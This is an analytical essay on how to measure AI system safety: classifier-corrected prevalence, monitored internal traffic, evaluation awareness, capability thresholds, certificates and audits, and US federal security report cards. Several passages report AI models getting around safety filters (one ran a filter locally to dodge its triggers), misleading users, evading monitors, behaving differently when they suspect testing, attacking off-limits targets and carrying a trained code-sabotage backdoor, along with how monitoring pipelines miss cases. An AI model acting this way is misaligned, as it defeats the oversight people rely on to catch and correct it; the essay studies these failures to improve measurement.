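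Pieces had announced more than 5.4 million inpatient summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. At the advertised rate, up to 54 of them would contain a severe error. With so many outputs available, expert reading time limits the review. A company can save that time by having software screen the outputs and asking clinicians to read only those it flags. But if the software catches only 60% of severe errors, finding no confirmed error in 300,000 outputs supports a claim of no better than 1 severe error in 60,000.

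Refuting such a claim can take much less work than supporting it, so buyers can catch a badly wrong claim even when they could not confirm a correct one. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, for example, a hospital that carefully read 3,000 summaries would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one severe error.

The 2025 case against Workado by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, concerned a tool for detecting text written by AI. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), Workado claimed the tool was over 98% accurate across all types of text from AI programs. The National Law Review quoted the FTC's finding that independent tests on general-purpose content showed 53% accuracy.

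An FTC official said Workado's detector "did no better than a coin toss". The FTC's final order bars the company from advertising the detector's accuracy without competent and reliable evidence. CyberScoop reported that Workado must also keep its test data for review and send customers a letter drafted by the FTC. The company did not formally acknowledge wrongdoing.

Even if a detector of AI-written essays really is 98% accurate, a large share of the students it flags can be innocent. Suppose AI wrote 50 of 1,000 essays and the detector is right 98% of the time on both AI and human essays. It flags 49 of the 50 AI essays and 19 of the 950 human ones, so 28% of the flagged students are innocent. This share grows as the thing being detected gets rarer, which is a serious problem for anyone counting rare failures in live use.

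### Estimating prevalence with an imperfect detector

*Prevalence* is the share of live use in which a given kind of failure or harmful content occurs. To estimate it, a company draws a random sample of conversations and labels each one with a *classifier*, usually another AI model. People then read some of the conversations the classifier flagged and some it passed, to find out how often each label is wrong. The company uses those error rates to correct the flagged share.

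The correction needs two properties of the classifier. Its *sensitivity* (Se) is the share of real cases that it flags, and its *specificity* (Sp) is the share of all other conversations that it correctly leaves alone. If *p* is the true prevalence, the flagged share *q* consists of real cases plus false alarms:

*q* = Se × *p* + (1 − Sp) × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives the formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

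*p* = (*q* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity flags 0.15% of conversations. The true prevalence of harmful conversations is then (0.0015 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0005 / 0.799, or about 0.06%. In a million conversations, about 626 are harmful, and the classifier flags 501 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,374 harmless ones, or about 999, so two-thirds of its 1,500 flags are false alarms.

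Small errors in specificity greatly change the estimated prevalence. At 99.95%, the same flagged share would imply a prevalence of 0.125%, twice as high, and at 99.85% it would imply a prevalence of zero. To measure specificity this precisely, people have to read a large number of conversations. If they checked 10,000 harmless conversations and found ten false alarms, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate would run from about 0.05% to 0.18%, and the corrected prevalence could be anywhere from zero to about 0.13%.

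Having people check the flagged conversations is more efficient. If they find that a third are real cases, the company can multiply 0.15% by a third and divide by the sensitivity, which gives the same 0.06% without an estimate of specificity. Sensitivity is still hard to measure because the missed cases are among the conversations the classifier passed. In this example, a reviewer would have to read about 8,000 passed conversations to find one missed case. Companies can instead test the classifier on invented cases, but real ones may be harder to detect.

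YouTube's *violative view rate*, an older and simpler example of a live failure rate, is the share of all views that go to videos breaking YouTube's rules. YouTube estimates it by sampling views and having people review the videos. When it began publishing the rate in 2021, it put the figure for the end of 2020 at 0.16% to 0.18%. Because the rate counts views, it gives more weight to harmful videos that more people watch. A count of removed videos is harder to interpret, since it rises both when people upload more harmful videos and when YouTube gets better at finding them. But the violative view rate can also change when YouTube changes its rules.

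### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave prevalence estimates for three kinds of mental-health concern.

| Possible signs of | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

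The suicide figure for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts more generally. Some users appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added up.

OpenAI warned that small differences in method can change such low figures considerably, and explained in a footnote that catching enough real cases means accepting some false alarms. But it did not give its classifier's sensitivity or specificity, or say whether it had corrected the percentages. If the 0.15% were an uncorrected share from a classifier like the one in the worked example, about 500,000 users a week would be showing signs of suicidal planning, compared with 1.2 million if the 0.15% is taken at face value.

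That larger number comes from Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, which multiplied the percentages by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and called the results "disturbingly large". Platformer still welcomed OpenAI's publication of the estimates and hoped for updated figures within a year. Steven Adler, who had led safety research projects at OpenAI, was more critical. In a New York Times article published a day after the estimates and discussed by Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University, he objected that OpenAI had given no earlier rates for comparison and called for regular reports like YouTube's.

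Adler's objection is strong because a single estimate can't show whether a product is getting safer. OpenAI cautioned that later measurements might not be comparable as its methods changed. A company can largely solve this by running the old and new classifiers on the same sample whenever it switches, so readers can see how much of a change in the estimate comes from the method.

The estimates also don't measure how often ChatGPT failed these users. People in distress would use a perfectly safe chatbot too, and Platformer noted that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. The only figures OpenAI reported for the model's behaviour in live use were falls of 65% to 80% in undesirable responses, depending on the category. A regulator would want the actual rates as well, because a 65% fall could be from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%.

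Some failures happen outside the model's responses. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers one such failure, along with OpenAI's first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. Statistically correcting for cases that a detector misses doesn't help a family that never got the alert.

### Rates from monitored traffic

Developers also monitor how their own staff use new models. In its July card for Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model had tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions in "less than 0.01% of monitored completions" (a completion is one output from the model). In one case, after a filter wrongly blocked a code change, an early version of the model ran the filter on its own machine to find and avoid what was triggering it. Anthropic also reported a rate below 0.01% for answers that misled users about how the model had reached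 them.

Without a count, "less than 0.01%" could mean one in 11,000 or one in a million. The figure also looks small because it is a rate per completion. An AI agent may produce 100 completions during one job, so a rate just under 0.01% could affect nearly one job in 100. The traffic was internal and included some test transcripts, so the figure doesn't measure customers' use.

A document that Anthropic published in April about an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, shows more clearly how much the monitoring catches. One monitor read a quarter of the outputs in which the model took actions through the most common agent software, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use. It flagged about 1% of what it read. A second stage discarded 95% of those flags, and about 30 summaries a week reached a researcher. When Anthropic planted five transcripts of bad behaviour in a day's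 traffic, the second stage passed on four. It had failed to pass on two real incidents in which the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs.

If the monitoring of Opus 5 worked similarly, the published rate depends heavily on the second stage's filters. Anthropic said it regularly updates these filters without measuring how many real cases the changes miss. That weakens Anthropic's comparison between models, in which Opus 5 got around restrictions about as often as Mythos 5. Anthropic has since extended the monitoring to most other internal use of AI agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. This should make future rates more representative but harder to compare with July's.

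Imperfect detection has little effect on the estimated rate of clumsy overreach. One of Anthropic's monitors caught 72% of cases in a set of invented examples, and at that sensitivity a measured rate of 0.01% implies a true rate of about 0.014%. Deliberate concealment can make the true rate impossible to estimate, because no correction works when the monitor catches almost nothing. A tester from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a way of attacking the monitor that it almost never caught.

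Before release, OpenAI compared Astra with Sol on 54,218 real tasks that its staff had given its coding tool. Both models redid the last step of each conversation, with another AI model simulating the responses of outside software. A monitor then graded the results for severity from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above (0.063%) and Sol received 73 (0.135%).

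This is a better comparison than two separate live rates because both models faced the same tasks. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI also gave the counts and the denominator, which Anthropic did not. OpenAI cautioned that the results reflect its internal use better than customers' use, where the tasks differ.

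More troublingly, the monitor may be worse at catching Astra's severe cases. It relied on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found in other tests that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's severe cases, it would have had to catch only about 42% of Astra's for the two models to have the same actual rate. A drop that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the difference. Publishing the monitor's sensitivity for each model would show how much.

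### Why test rates are higher

Failure rates in tests are often far higher than in ordinary use because developers choose hard cases. OpenAI built many of its safety tests from conversations in which earlier models had responded badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. In its October 2025 tests on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated GPT-5 fell short 9% of the time, compared with 23% for the previous version. These rates are useful for comparing the two versions but are a poor guide to how often users get a bad response.

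The Astra card has a similar contrast. In simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, Sol caused an unintended outcome 18.8% of the time and Astra 3.4%. With the default customer instructions about when to ask for approval, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. In the simulation based on real coding tasks, severe flags came up in about one task in 740 for Sol and one in 1,600 for Astra. The tests count different kinds of failure, and Astra was safer in all of them, but the size of the difference varied. A deployer would need to know that size to estimate the benefit of switching.

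Live data can make tests more realistic. In August 2026, Transluce, a research organisation, published an evaluation of 77 versions of AI models in more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users in crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about how real people discuss mental health with the companies' chatbots. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for three older models. Testing each model on the same conversations allows a comparison that isn't possible in live use, where every conversation is different.

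A deployer could combine the two kinds of evidence by multiplying how often a situation arises by how often the model fails in it. If 560,000 of a chatbot's users show signs of psychosis or mania each week, a 2% failure rate would mean about 11,000 people and a 36% rate about 200,000. Both numbers are probably too high, because Transluce designed many of its simulated users to be difficult cases. A test that drew its cases in proportion to live traffic would remove that bias.

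### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because of *evaluation awareness*, meaning that it recognises it is being tested. In OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model's reasoning mentioned a possible test, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, so awareness expressed in the reasoning does not explain its advantage.

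However, models don't always write down their suspicions. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported that Anthropic used tools for examining a model's internal workings and found that Mythos Preview suspected a test without mentioning it in about 29% of transcripts. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with this awareness, some kinds of bad behaviour increased modestly, especially cooperation with misuse, while the effects on deception were limited. Test results for the behaviours that increased had therefore been somewhat too favourable.

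A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also raise its measured failure rate. In simulated hacking exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra sometimes attacked outside targets that were off limits. The model often considered that its environment might be simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that the environment was simulated, the test overstates the danger. The institute has not yet established whether this was the case.

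Anthropic's April document describes data from real internal use as "inherently immune" to these problems. That is mostly right and is a strong reason to publish live rates alongside test results. But a model can also mistake real work for a test. In one case from the Opus 5 card, the model used a forbidden method to fetch a web page. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal workings suggested that it was considering how a grader would see this, although it was not in training.

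A more basic limit is that live data covers only situations that have already come up. Anthropic once trained a model to start inserting flaws into code only after it had worked across several sessions with the same memory file. An audit missed this behaviour, and nothing in Anthropic's internal use at the time would have triggered it. The behaviour's live failure rate would have been zero until somebody introduced a tool that gave the model such a memory.

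## Yes-or-no findings, certificates and process audits

A developer has to decide before release, on whatever evidence exists, whether a model might help someone make a biological weapon, because it can't wait for a failure rate from live use. That decision is yes or no, as is a buyer's decision to sign a contract or an insurer's decision to offer cover. Readers of a published rate still have to work out what to do about it. Fixing a limit in advance settles that question, and makes it harder for a company that dislikes a result to dismiss it afterwards.

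A yes-or-no finding also makes it easier to hold a named person responsible. If an executive signs a statement that a model lacks some dangerous ability and the model turns out to have it, the executive was clearly wrong. Signing off on a table of rates commits the executive to much less. Few buyers could use such a table, either. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 runs to more than 190 pages, and a small firm choosing an email assistant probably employs nobody who can interpret it.

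Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many of the important details are legitimately confidential. Some would help attackers. This is a good reason to withhold the wording of a successful attack, but a much weaker reason to withhold the success rate, since an attacker would learn little from it about how to get in.

### Claude Opus 5 and biological weapons

A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability that a developer defines in advance and checks each model against. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known kind of weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind of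 such weapon. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and found that it "does not cross" CB-2.

Anthropic ran five kinds of automated test, three for CB-1 and two for CB-2. It had set a threshold for each and considers any result above it notable.

| Test | Anthropic's mark | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in acquiring a virus (two tasks) | 0.80 | 0.802 and 0.872 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.59 |
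| Designing DNA that gets past suppliers' screening | 10 of 10 pathogens | 7 of 10 |
| Modelling and designing RNA sequences | 75th percentile of 57 skilled people; a second mark at the best of them | above the first mark |
| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | score of a standard protein model | above the mark |

Anthropic wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold. It had already treated weaker models as if they did, so it gave Opus 5 the same protections, including filters that block dangerous requests and security against theft of the model. This is a sensible way to use a yes-or-no threshold when the evidence is unclear, because unneeded protections would block some requests needlessly, but leaving out needed ones could lead to deaths.

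On the two CB-2 tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers the stronger model in biology. Anthropic relied on other evidence to conclude that Opus 5 falls short of CB-2. In a small trial, each model had to plan a 24-hour, $10,000 project by itself to design 30 proteins that would bind to GDF-8, which regulates muscle, but not to the nearly identical GDF-11. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, at different settings. In one attempt, it stopped trying to distinguish the two proteins and produced 17 unranked designs. In the other, it produced none because it kept getting stuck verifying its own work.

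Three runs are very little evidence. If the two models were equally likely to succeed and only one run succeeded, there would be a one-in-three chance that it was the Mythos 5 run. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not done these experiments at scale, though it saw the same endless checking in other tasks, which adds some support. It held no sessions with expert human testers and ran no trials of how much the model helps people, because it judged that Opus 5 was no advance on Mythos 5. The finding therefore depends heavily on Anthropic's earlier conclusions about Mythos 5.

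The model scored above Anthropic's marks on both relevant tests, but Anthropic gave more weight to its own judgement. Its finding, "does not cross", may well be right, though a reader who saw only those words would probably assume that the model had scored below some limit.

### Automated research and "very low" risk

The finding that Opus 5 does not cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research depends even more on judgement. A model would cross the threshold if it could replace the company's whole research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically sped up progress. For the second test, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace.

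Anthropic used to rule this out with a set of research tasks, because a model that failed them was probably far from the threshold. Opus 5 beats the human marks on all but two of the tasks, so Anthropic no longer counts them as evidence. It now relies most on the daily experience of its staff, to whom the model does not seem close to replacing senior researchers. It also estimates that AI has less than doubled the pace of its own work, but it publishes little of this data, for competitive reasons.

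Outsiders therefore learn only that a model is below the threshold, while Anthropic knows its own estimate. Defining the threshold as a doubling is still better than using an adjective, because a claim about a doubling can be wrong. If Anthropic published its estimate each time, even as a wide range, readers could see whether successive models were getting closer to the threshold.

Verbal scales give readers less information than numerical ones. In July, Anthropic rated the risk of serious harm from its models' own misaligned actions as "very low", but higher than for models before Mythos Preview. It had to state the increase separately because the scale can't show a rise within "very low". By September the rating was "low", which is useful to know, but the risk might have risen by a tenth or tenfold. The July card also called the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons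 "low but still not negligible", and outsiders can't tell whether the two uses of "low" refer to similar probabilities. Anthropic may have no defensible probability to give, and an invented one would be worse than a word, but it could still attach a rough range to each word.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra

OpenAI defines a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

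On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all the model's uses as an agent. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and, starting from an ordinary account, gained full control of a hardened operating system.

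A developer can give much stronger evidence that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, for the same reason that a break can show a system is insecure but nothing can show it is secure. A successful attack demonstrates the ability, but a failed one may only mean that the testers didn't draw out the model's full ability, which Anthropic concedes is hard even for experts. OpenAI's finding still involved some judgement, since one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems, but here too the company resolved the doubt in favour of stricter safeguards.

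The Astra announcements are good evidence for using pass/fail thresholds. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, long before any model came near its limit, and when one did, the company changed what it was doing within days. A higher benchmark score alone would not have committed the company to act.

OpenAI then made a second yes-or-no finding, that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and released Astra on September 3. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol, and described further layers of protection. *Path to Astra* does not state a minimum refusal rate for release, so readers can check the evidence of danger more easily than the evidence that the safeguards are sufficient.

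Thresholds also give little warning as a model approaches them. Anthropic's results on ExploitBench include both a count of complete attacks and partial credit for 16 steps towards one. On partial credit, when the test prompted models to keep trying, Sonnet 5 scored 31%, Opus 4.8 scored 40% and Opus 5 scored 70%. Sonnet 5 built no complete attacks, Opus 4.8 built two and Opus 5 built 99, so the count alone would have made the first two models look nearly harmless.

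A summary for readers who don't want to read the whole card can still give more than a pass/fail verdict. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) condensed the Astra card into seven points, including the unfavorable finding that the model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

### How precise developers' thresholds are

Twelve AI companies have published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

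The criteria start from a *risk tolerance*, the greatest risk a company will accept, stated as the probability and severity of harm. The company should then pair measurable signs of danger with measurable requirements for safeguards. For example, it might commit to blocking 99.9% of dangerous requests once a model can complete half the steps of some attack. If it can't meet the requirement, it should stop.

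Overall scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, often because its thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A company that copied the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the gap does not come from technical difficulty.

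The scores depend on subjective grading of documents against demanding criteria that one of the co-authors had helped to write. A company may manage risk better than its framework suggests, but outsiders trying to hold it to its word have to rely on the document. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. It would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise to keep risk "acceptable". The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, so most of these frameworks also lack such a person to hold responsible. The accountability argument for pass/fail claims is a good one, but it works only if the threshold is precise enough to show when a company has failed to meet it.

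### What the certificates cover

A certificate involves an outside assessor, unlike a developer's own finding. One of the two certificates that AI vendors are most likely to show a buyer is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and procedures for assessing risk. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not address how an AI agent behaves. A vendor could therefore be certified even if half of the attacks on its email assistant succeed. Certificates of this type normally last three years, with a lighter audit every year.

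AIUC-1 comes closer to assessing the product itself, because it covers specific deployments of an agent, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025 with more than 50 controls, some of them aimed at prompt injection and unauthorised actions. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a vendor of customer-service agents, puts the process at roughly four to ten weeks. The certificate lasts 12 months, and the agent must be technically tested at least every three months. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 and its successor, Fable 5.2, on November 9, so an agent's underlying model can change between two tests.

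Zeltser found several weaknesses in AIUC-1. It does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the certificate covers. The vendor also picks the auditor, as with SOC 2, an older attestation of general security controls. Paperwork alone can satisfy the requirement in some areas that call for judgement. Buyers should ask which versions the audit covered and what the latest quarterly test found.

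His most serious concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, because the companies they rated paid them. AIUC's founders reply that they would bear the losses if certified agents failed, which does give them a real incentive to be strict. Insurance could also eventually provide better information than a certificate, because an insurer has to turn its opinion of a product into a premium, which is a number, and its claims records will show whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

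### Audits with a stated level of confidence

Two auditors can both write "meets the standard" after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such audits. At AAL-1, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. By AAL-4, they would be able to rule out significant deception by the company, but AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for leading-edge AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers.

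An assurance level describes how thoroughly the auditor examined a system, so a system audited at AAL-2 may be no safer than one audited at AAL-1. Buyers could easily misread the level as a safety grade. Used properly, it gives some indication of how much to trust a yes-or-no finding, somewhat as a confidence interval does for a rate.

An audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so the proposal would also require each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when they no longer hold. Auditors would combine occasional deep reviews with automated monitoring and extra checks after a new release or a serious incident. They could publish a summary and give the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, which would address much of the concern about helping attackers.

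The co-authors include staff of AIUC and of organisations that test models, some of which would probably gain work from such a system. But they acknowledge that auditing could turn into a box-ticking exercise, and recommend a separate body that oversees the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

### Assurance through engineering process

Some security engineers distrust both the benchmark score and the threshold. In *On AI Security*, Schneier (2026) recommended a report that takes this view, *No Security Meter for AI* (2026), from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML). BIML holds that security emerges from a whole system and that no benchmark can capture it. It also cites research from the University of California, Berkeley, which found that eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents were open to cheating and that near-perfect scores were possible without completing a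 single task.

BIML bases its alternative on the history of security for ordinary software. In the 1990s, security testers mostly attacked finished programs from the outside. Over the following decades, the field moved on to inspecting code, then to analysing risks in a program's design, and eventually to assessing how companies build software. The best-known of these assessments is the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), which BIML co-founder Gary McGraw helped create in 2008. BIML thinks AI security is about where software security was in 1998, and that good assurance processes are the way to make progress now.

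The objection to benchmarks is strongest against tests of ability. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench shows that it is good at attacking software, but doesn't measure whether an outsider could hijack it. An attack success rate measures vulnerability to hijacking directly, although only for the attackers who took part. Like BIML, *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026), which grew out of a workshop on AI agents in computer security, questions current benchmarks, but it recommends repairing them, for instance with tests that change as threats do. Fortune (2026) reported in April that people working on AI security standards still disagreed about what it means to measure a system's security.

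Process evidence can accurately describe what companies do without showing which activities prevent breaches. BSIMM's assessors, for example, record whether a company has adopted each of 128 activities, according to *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025). Without data on outcomes, companies face the problem Herley described, in which nobody can ever justify dropping a security measure.

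Getting that data would be difficult. Companies with the most to lose probably adopt more of the activities and also attract more attackers, so a useful activity could look harmful in a simple comparison. A researcher who tested all 128 activities at the usual 5% significance level should also expect about six to seem to matter even if none did. Brundage and colleagues do propose that auditors' standards change in response to real-world outcomes.

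Anthropic's filter for cyberattack requests is an example of what a process audit can miss. In July, an auditor could have correctly recorded it as a safeguard in place. Only the attack tests in September showed how much its hand-offs to Opus 4.8 helped attackers.

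## US federal security metrics, from FISMA report cards to FedRAMP 20x

The Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA) of 2002 requires every US federal agency to protect its computer systems in proportion to the risk and to test those protections at least once a year. Agencies report the results to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), as do their inspectors general, who audit them independently. According to House Oversight Committee Republicans' *FISMA Grades*, a House committee turned these reports into annual letter grades. The grades scored the kind of process evidence that BIML favours for AI. The State Department later based a very different score on scans of individual machines.

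### What the grades counted

The House Government Reform Committee's *Sixth Report Card on Computer Security at Federal Departments and Agencies* (2006) shows how an agency could earn 100 points.

| Category | Points | What earned them |
|---|---|---|
| Annual testing | 20 | Share of systems reviewed during the year |
| Certification | 20 | Share of systems formally approved, with tested controls and contingency plans |
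| Configuration | 20 | Having an agency-wide policy on secure settings, less deductions for products where few systems followed it |
| Plans to fix weaknesses | 15 | Having such plans and tracking them |
| Incident response | 15 | Following documented procedures for reporting incidents |
| Training | 10 | Mainly the share of staff trained |

Many of these are measured quantities, but they measure activity. An agency that reviewed every system and found serious flaws in all of them earned the same testing points as one that found none. No points depended on how many attacks had succeeded or how long known flaws had stayed open. However, an agency lost all its points for certified systems if its inspector general rated the certification process as failing.

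Scores could change far more in a year than security plausibly does. Between 2004 and 2005, the Department of the Interior fell from 77 to 41.5 and the State Department from 69.5 to 37.5. The housing department then went from a D+ to an A+ in one year. eWeek's *Uncle Sam Gets a C-Minus for Information Security* reported that the committee had given it a lot of credit for completing its first full inventory. An agency needs an inventory to know which machines to patch, but completing one doesn't make any machine harder to break into.

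In 2003, three inspectors general supplied no evaluation, so the committee relied on their agencies' own numbers. The Department of Veterans Affairs' score jumped from 50 to 76.5 that year and fell back to 50 the next, which suggests how much independent checking can matter. Defense and the Treasury roughly kept their 2003 scores in 2004, so self-reporting doesn't always inflate a grade.

### The paperwork charge and the OPM breach

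Alan Paller, research director of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, had complained that agencies were spending their security budgets on the reports FISMA required. He still thought rewards for better grades could bring huge improvements, according to Government Executive's *Agencies’ cybersecurity scores on the rise* (2007). But industry analysts quoted in Nextgov's *Federal computer security grade improves slightly in '07* (2008) said the committee should never have issued the grades, because congressional hearings had shown them to be meaningless.

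The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps records on federal employees, raised its report card score from 39 in 2001 to 98, an A+, in 2005. In 2015 it disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people. OPM (2006) attributed the A+ to monthly working-group meetings, compulsory awareness training, a better certification process and successful tests of its controls and contingency plans. It had also raised the share of staff in key security roles with specialised training from 67% to 96%, which earned it two extra points under the committee's 2005 method. Of these, only the tests bear directly on whether OPM's defences worked.

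The breach doesn't prove that the A+ was wrong, because an agency's systems, staff and attackers can change completely in the nine years that separated the two announcements. The 2008 report card is better evidence. *Eighth Report Card on Computer Security at Federal Departments and Agencies* (Davis, 2008) gave OPM an A-, but put an asterisk beside the grades that seemed trustworthy because financial audits had found no significant deficiencies. Only four of the 24 agencies got an asterisk, three with an A+ and the State Department with a C. OPM didn't get one, which meant that auditors had found at least a significant deficiency there.

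Congressman Tom Davis had sponsored FISMA, so this was a notable concession. The previous year, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had found persistent weaknesses that put sensitive data at significant risk, while agencies reported progress on their FISMA metrics. The charge that the grades rewarded paperwork is therefore fairly well supported for high grades. Low grades may have been more informative, since an agency that can't list its systems probably can't secure them.

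### The State Department's iPost score

iPost, the State Department's monitoring program, collected data on tens of thousands of Windows computers every few days to every two weeks, depending on the type of data. It gave each computer points for its weaknesses, so a higher score meant more risk. A missing patch cost 3 to 10 points depending on severity, and a missing or unapproved version of a standard program cost 5. A computer that lacked one critical patch, one medium patch and one standard program therefore scored 10 + 6 + 5 = 21. iPost added up the scores for each embassy or office, adjusted for size and gave the site a grade from A to F. Sites could see how they ranked against one another, and managers whose sites scored C- or worse for three months in a row were supposed to get a warning letter.

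John Streufert, the department's former security chief, told FedTech (2012) that the approach had cut risk by 90% in its first 12 months. Paller's employer, the SANS Institute, gave the programme an award in 2011.

GAO's *Information Security* (2011) reported that State Department staff fixed flaws faster than before, and that iPost checked controls far more often than the department's formal certification, which happened every three years. Of 40 officials surveyed, 32 found the scores for individual flaws very or moderately helpful in deciding what to fix first. Only 22 found it very or moderately helpful to rank sites against one another, and seven found it no help at all. One official used the letter grade to decide whether to fix flaws or do something else, and worked on flaws whenever the grade was below an A. This is a sensible way to divide up a working day, but it turns the score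 back into a pass/fail test.

GAO also found that the score covered only Windows computers, not the network's routers, firewalls or databases, and ignored matters such as physical security. The department had chosen the score's ten components largely because existing tools could measure them, and it couldn't show how far the points reflected the likelihood or impact of an attack on its own network. Its chief financial officer replied that covering every area was "impossible and impracticable", according to Nextgov's *GAO raps State's computer security monitoring program* (2011). That is a fair defence of using a partial score, but it doesn't justify describing a 90% fall in the score as a 90% fall in risk.

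The meaning of the 90% figure also depends on how flaws are scored. The department stretched the standard severity ratings to widen the gap between serious and minor flaws. Suppose a site has ten of the worst flaws, at 10 points each, and 100 minor ones, at 0.1 each. Fixing the ten worst cuts its score by 91%, from 110 to 10, and leaves 100 of its 110 flaws. Those ten were probably the right ones to fix, but how much safer the site is depends on how well the ratings match the flaws attackers exploit.

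Some scores fell for reasons unrelated to risk. Officials curved them for fairness and moved points between offices when a site couldn't fix a problem itself. Curving might explain some of the 90% drop, but moving points can't, because it changes a site's grade without changing the department's total.

Missing data was a bigger problem. iPost was supposed to scan every computer for flaws once a week, but when GAO examined 120 weekly scans at 15 sites, only 7% of the scans had reached every Windows computer, and 28% had reached less than 40% of them. The total number of computers also ranged from about 84,000 to 121,000 across iPost reports. Dividing the same number of points by the lower count gives an average per computer 44% higher than dividing by the higher count.

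A computer that the scanner had missed for 15 days got 5 points, plus one for each further week. After 50 days it had 10 points, the same as for a single worst-rated flaw. A computer with several such flaws could therefore score better unscanned than scanned. Missed scans probably had innocent causes, such as computers being switched off, but the rule gave site staff little reason to follow up on them. iPost was much stricter when a computer's management software stopped reporting properly. After a grace period, the computer got 100 points, plus 10 a day. Anyone who publishes a live failure rate for an AI system could likewise count missing data against the system.

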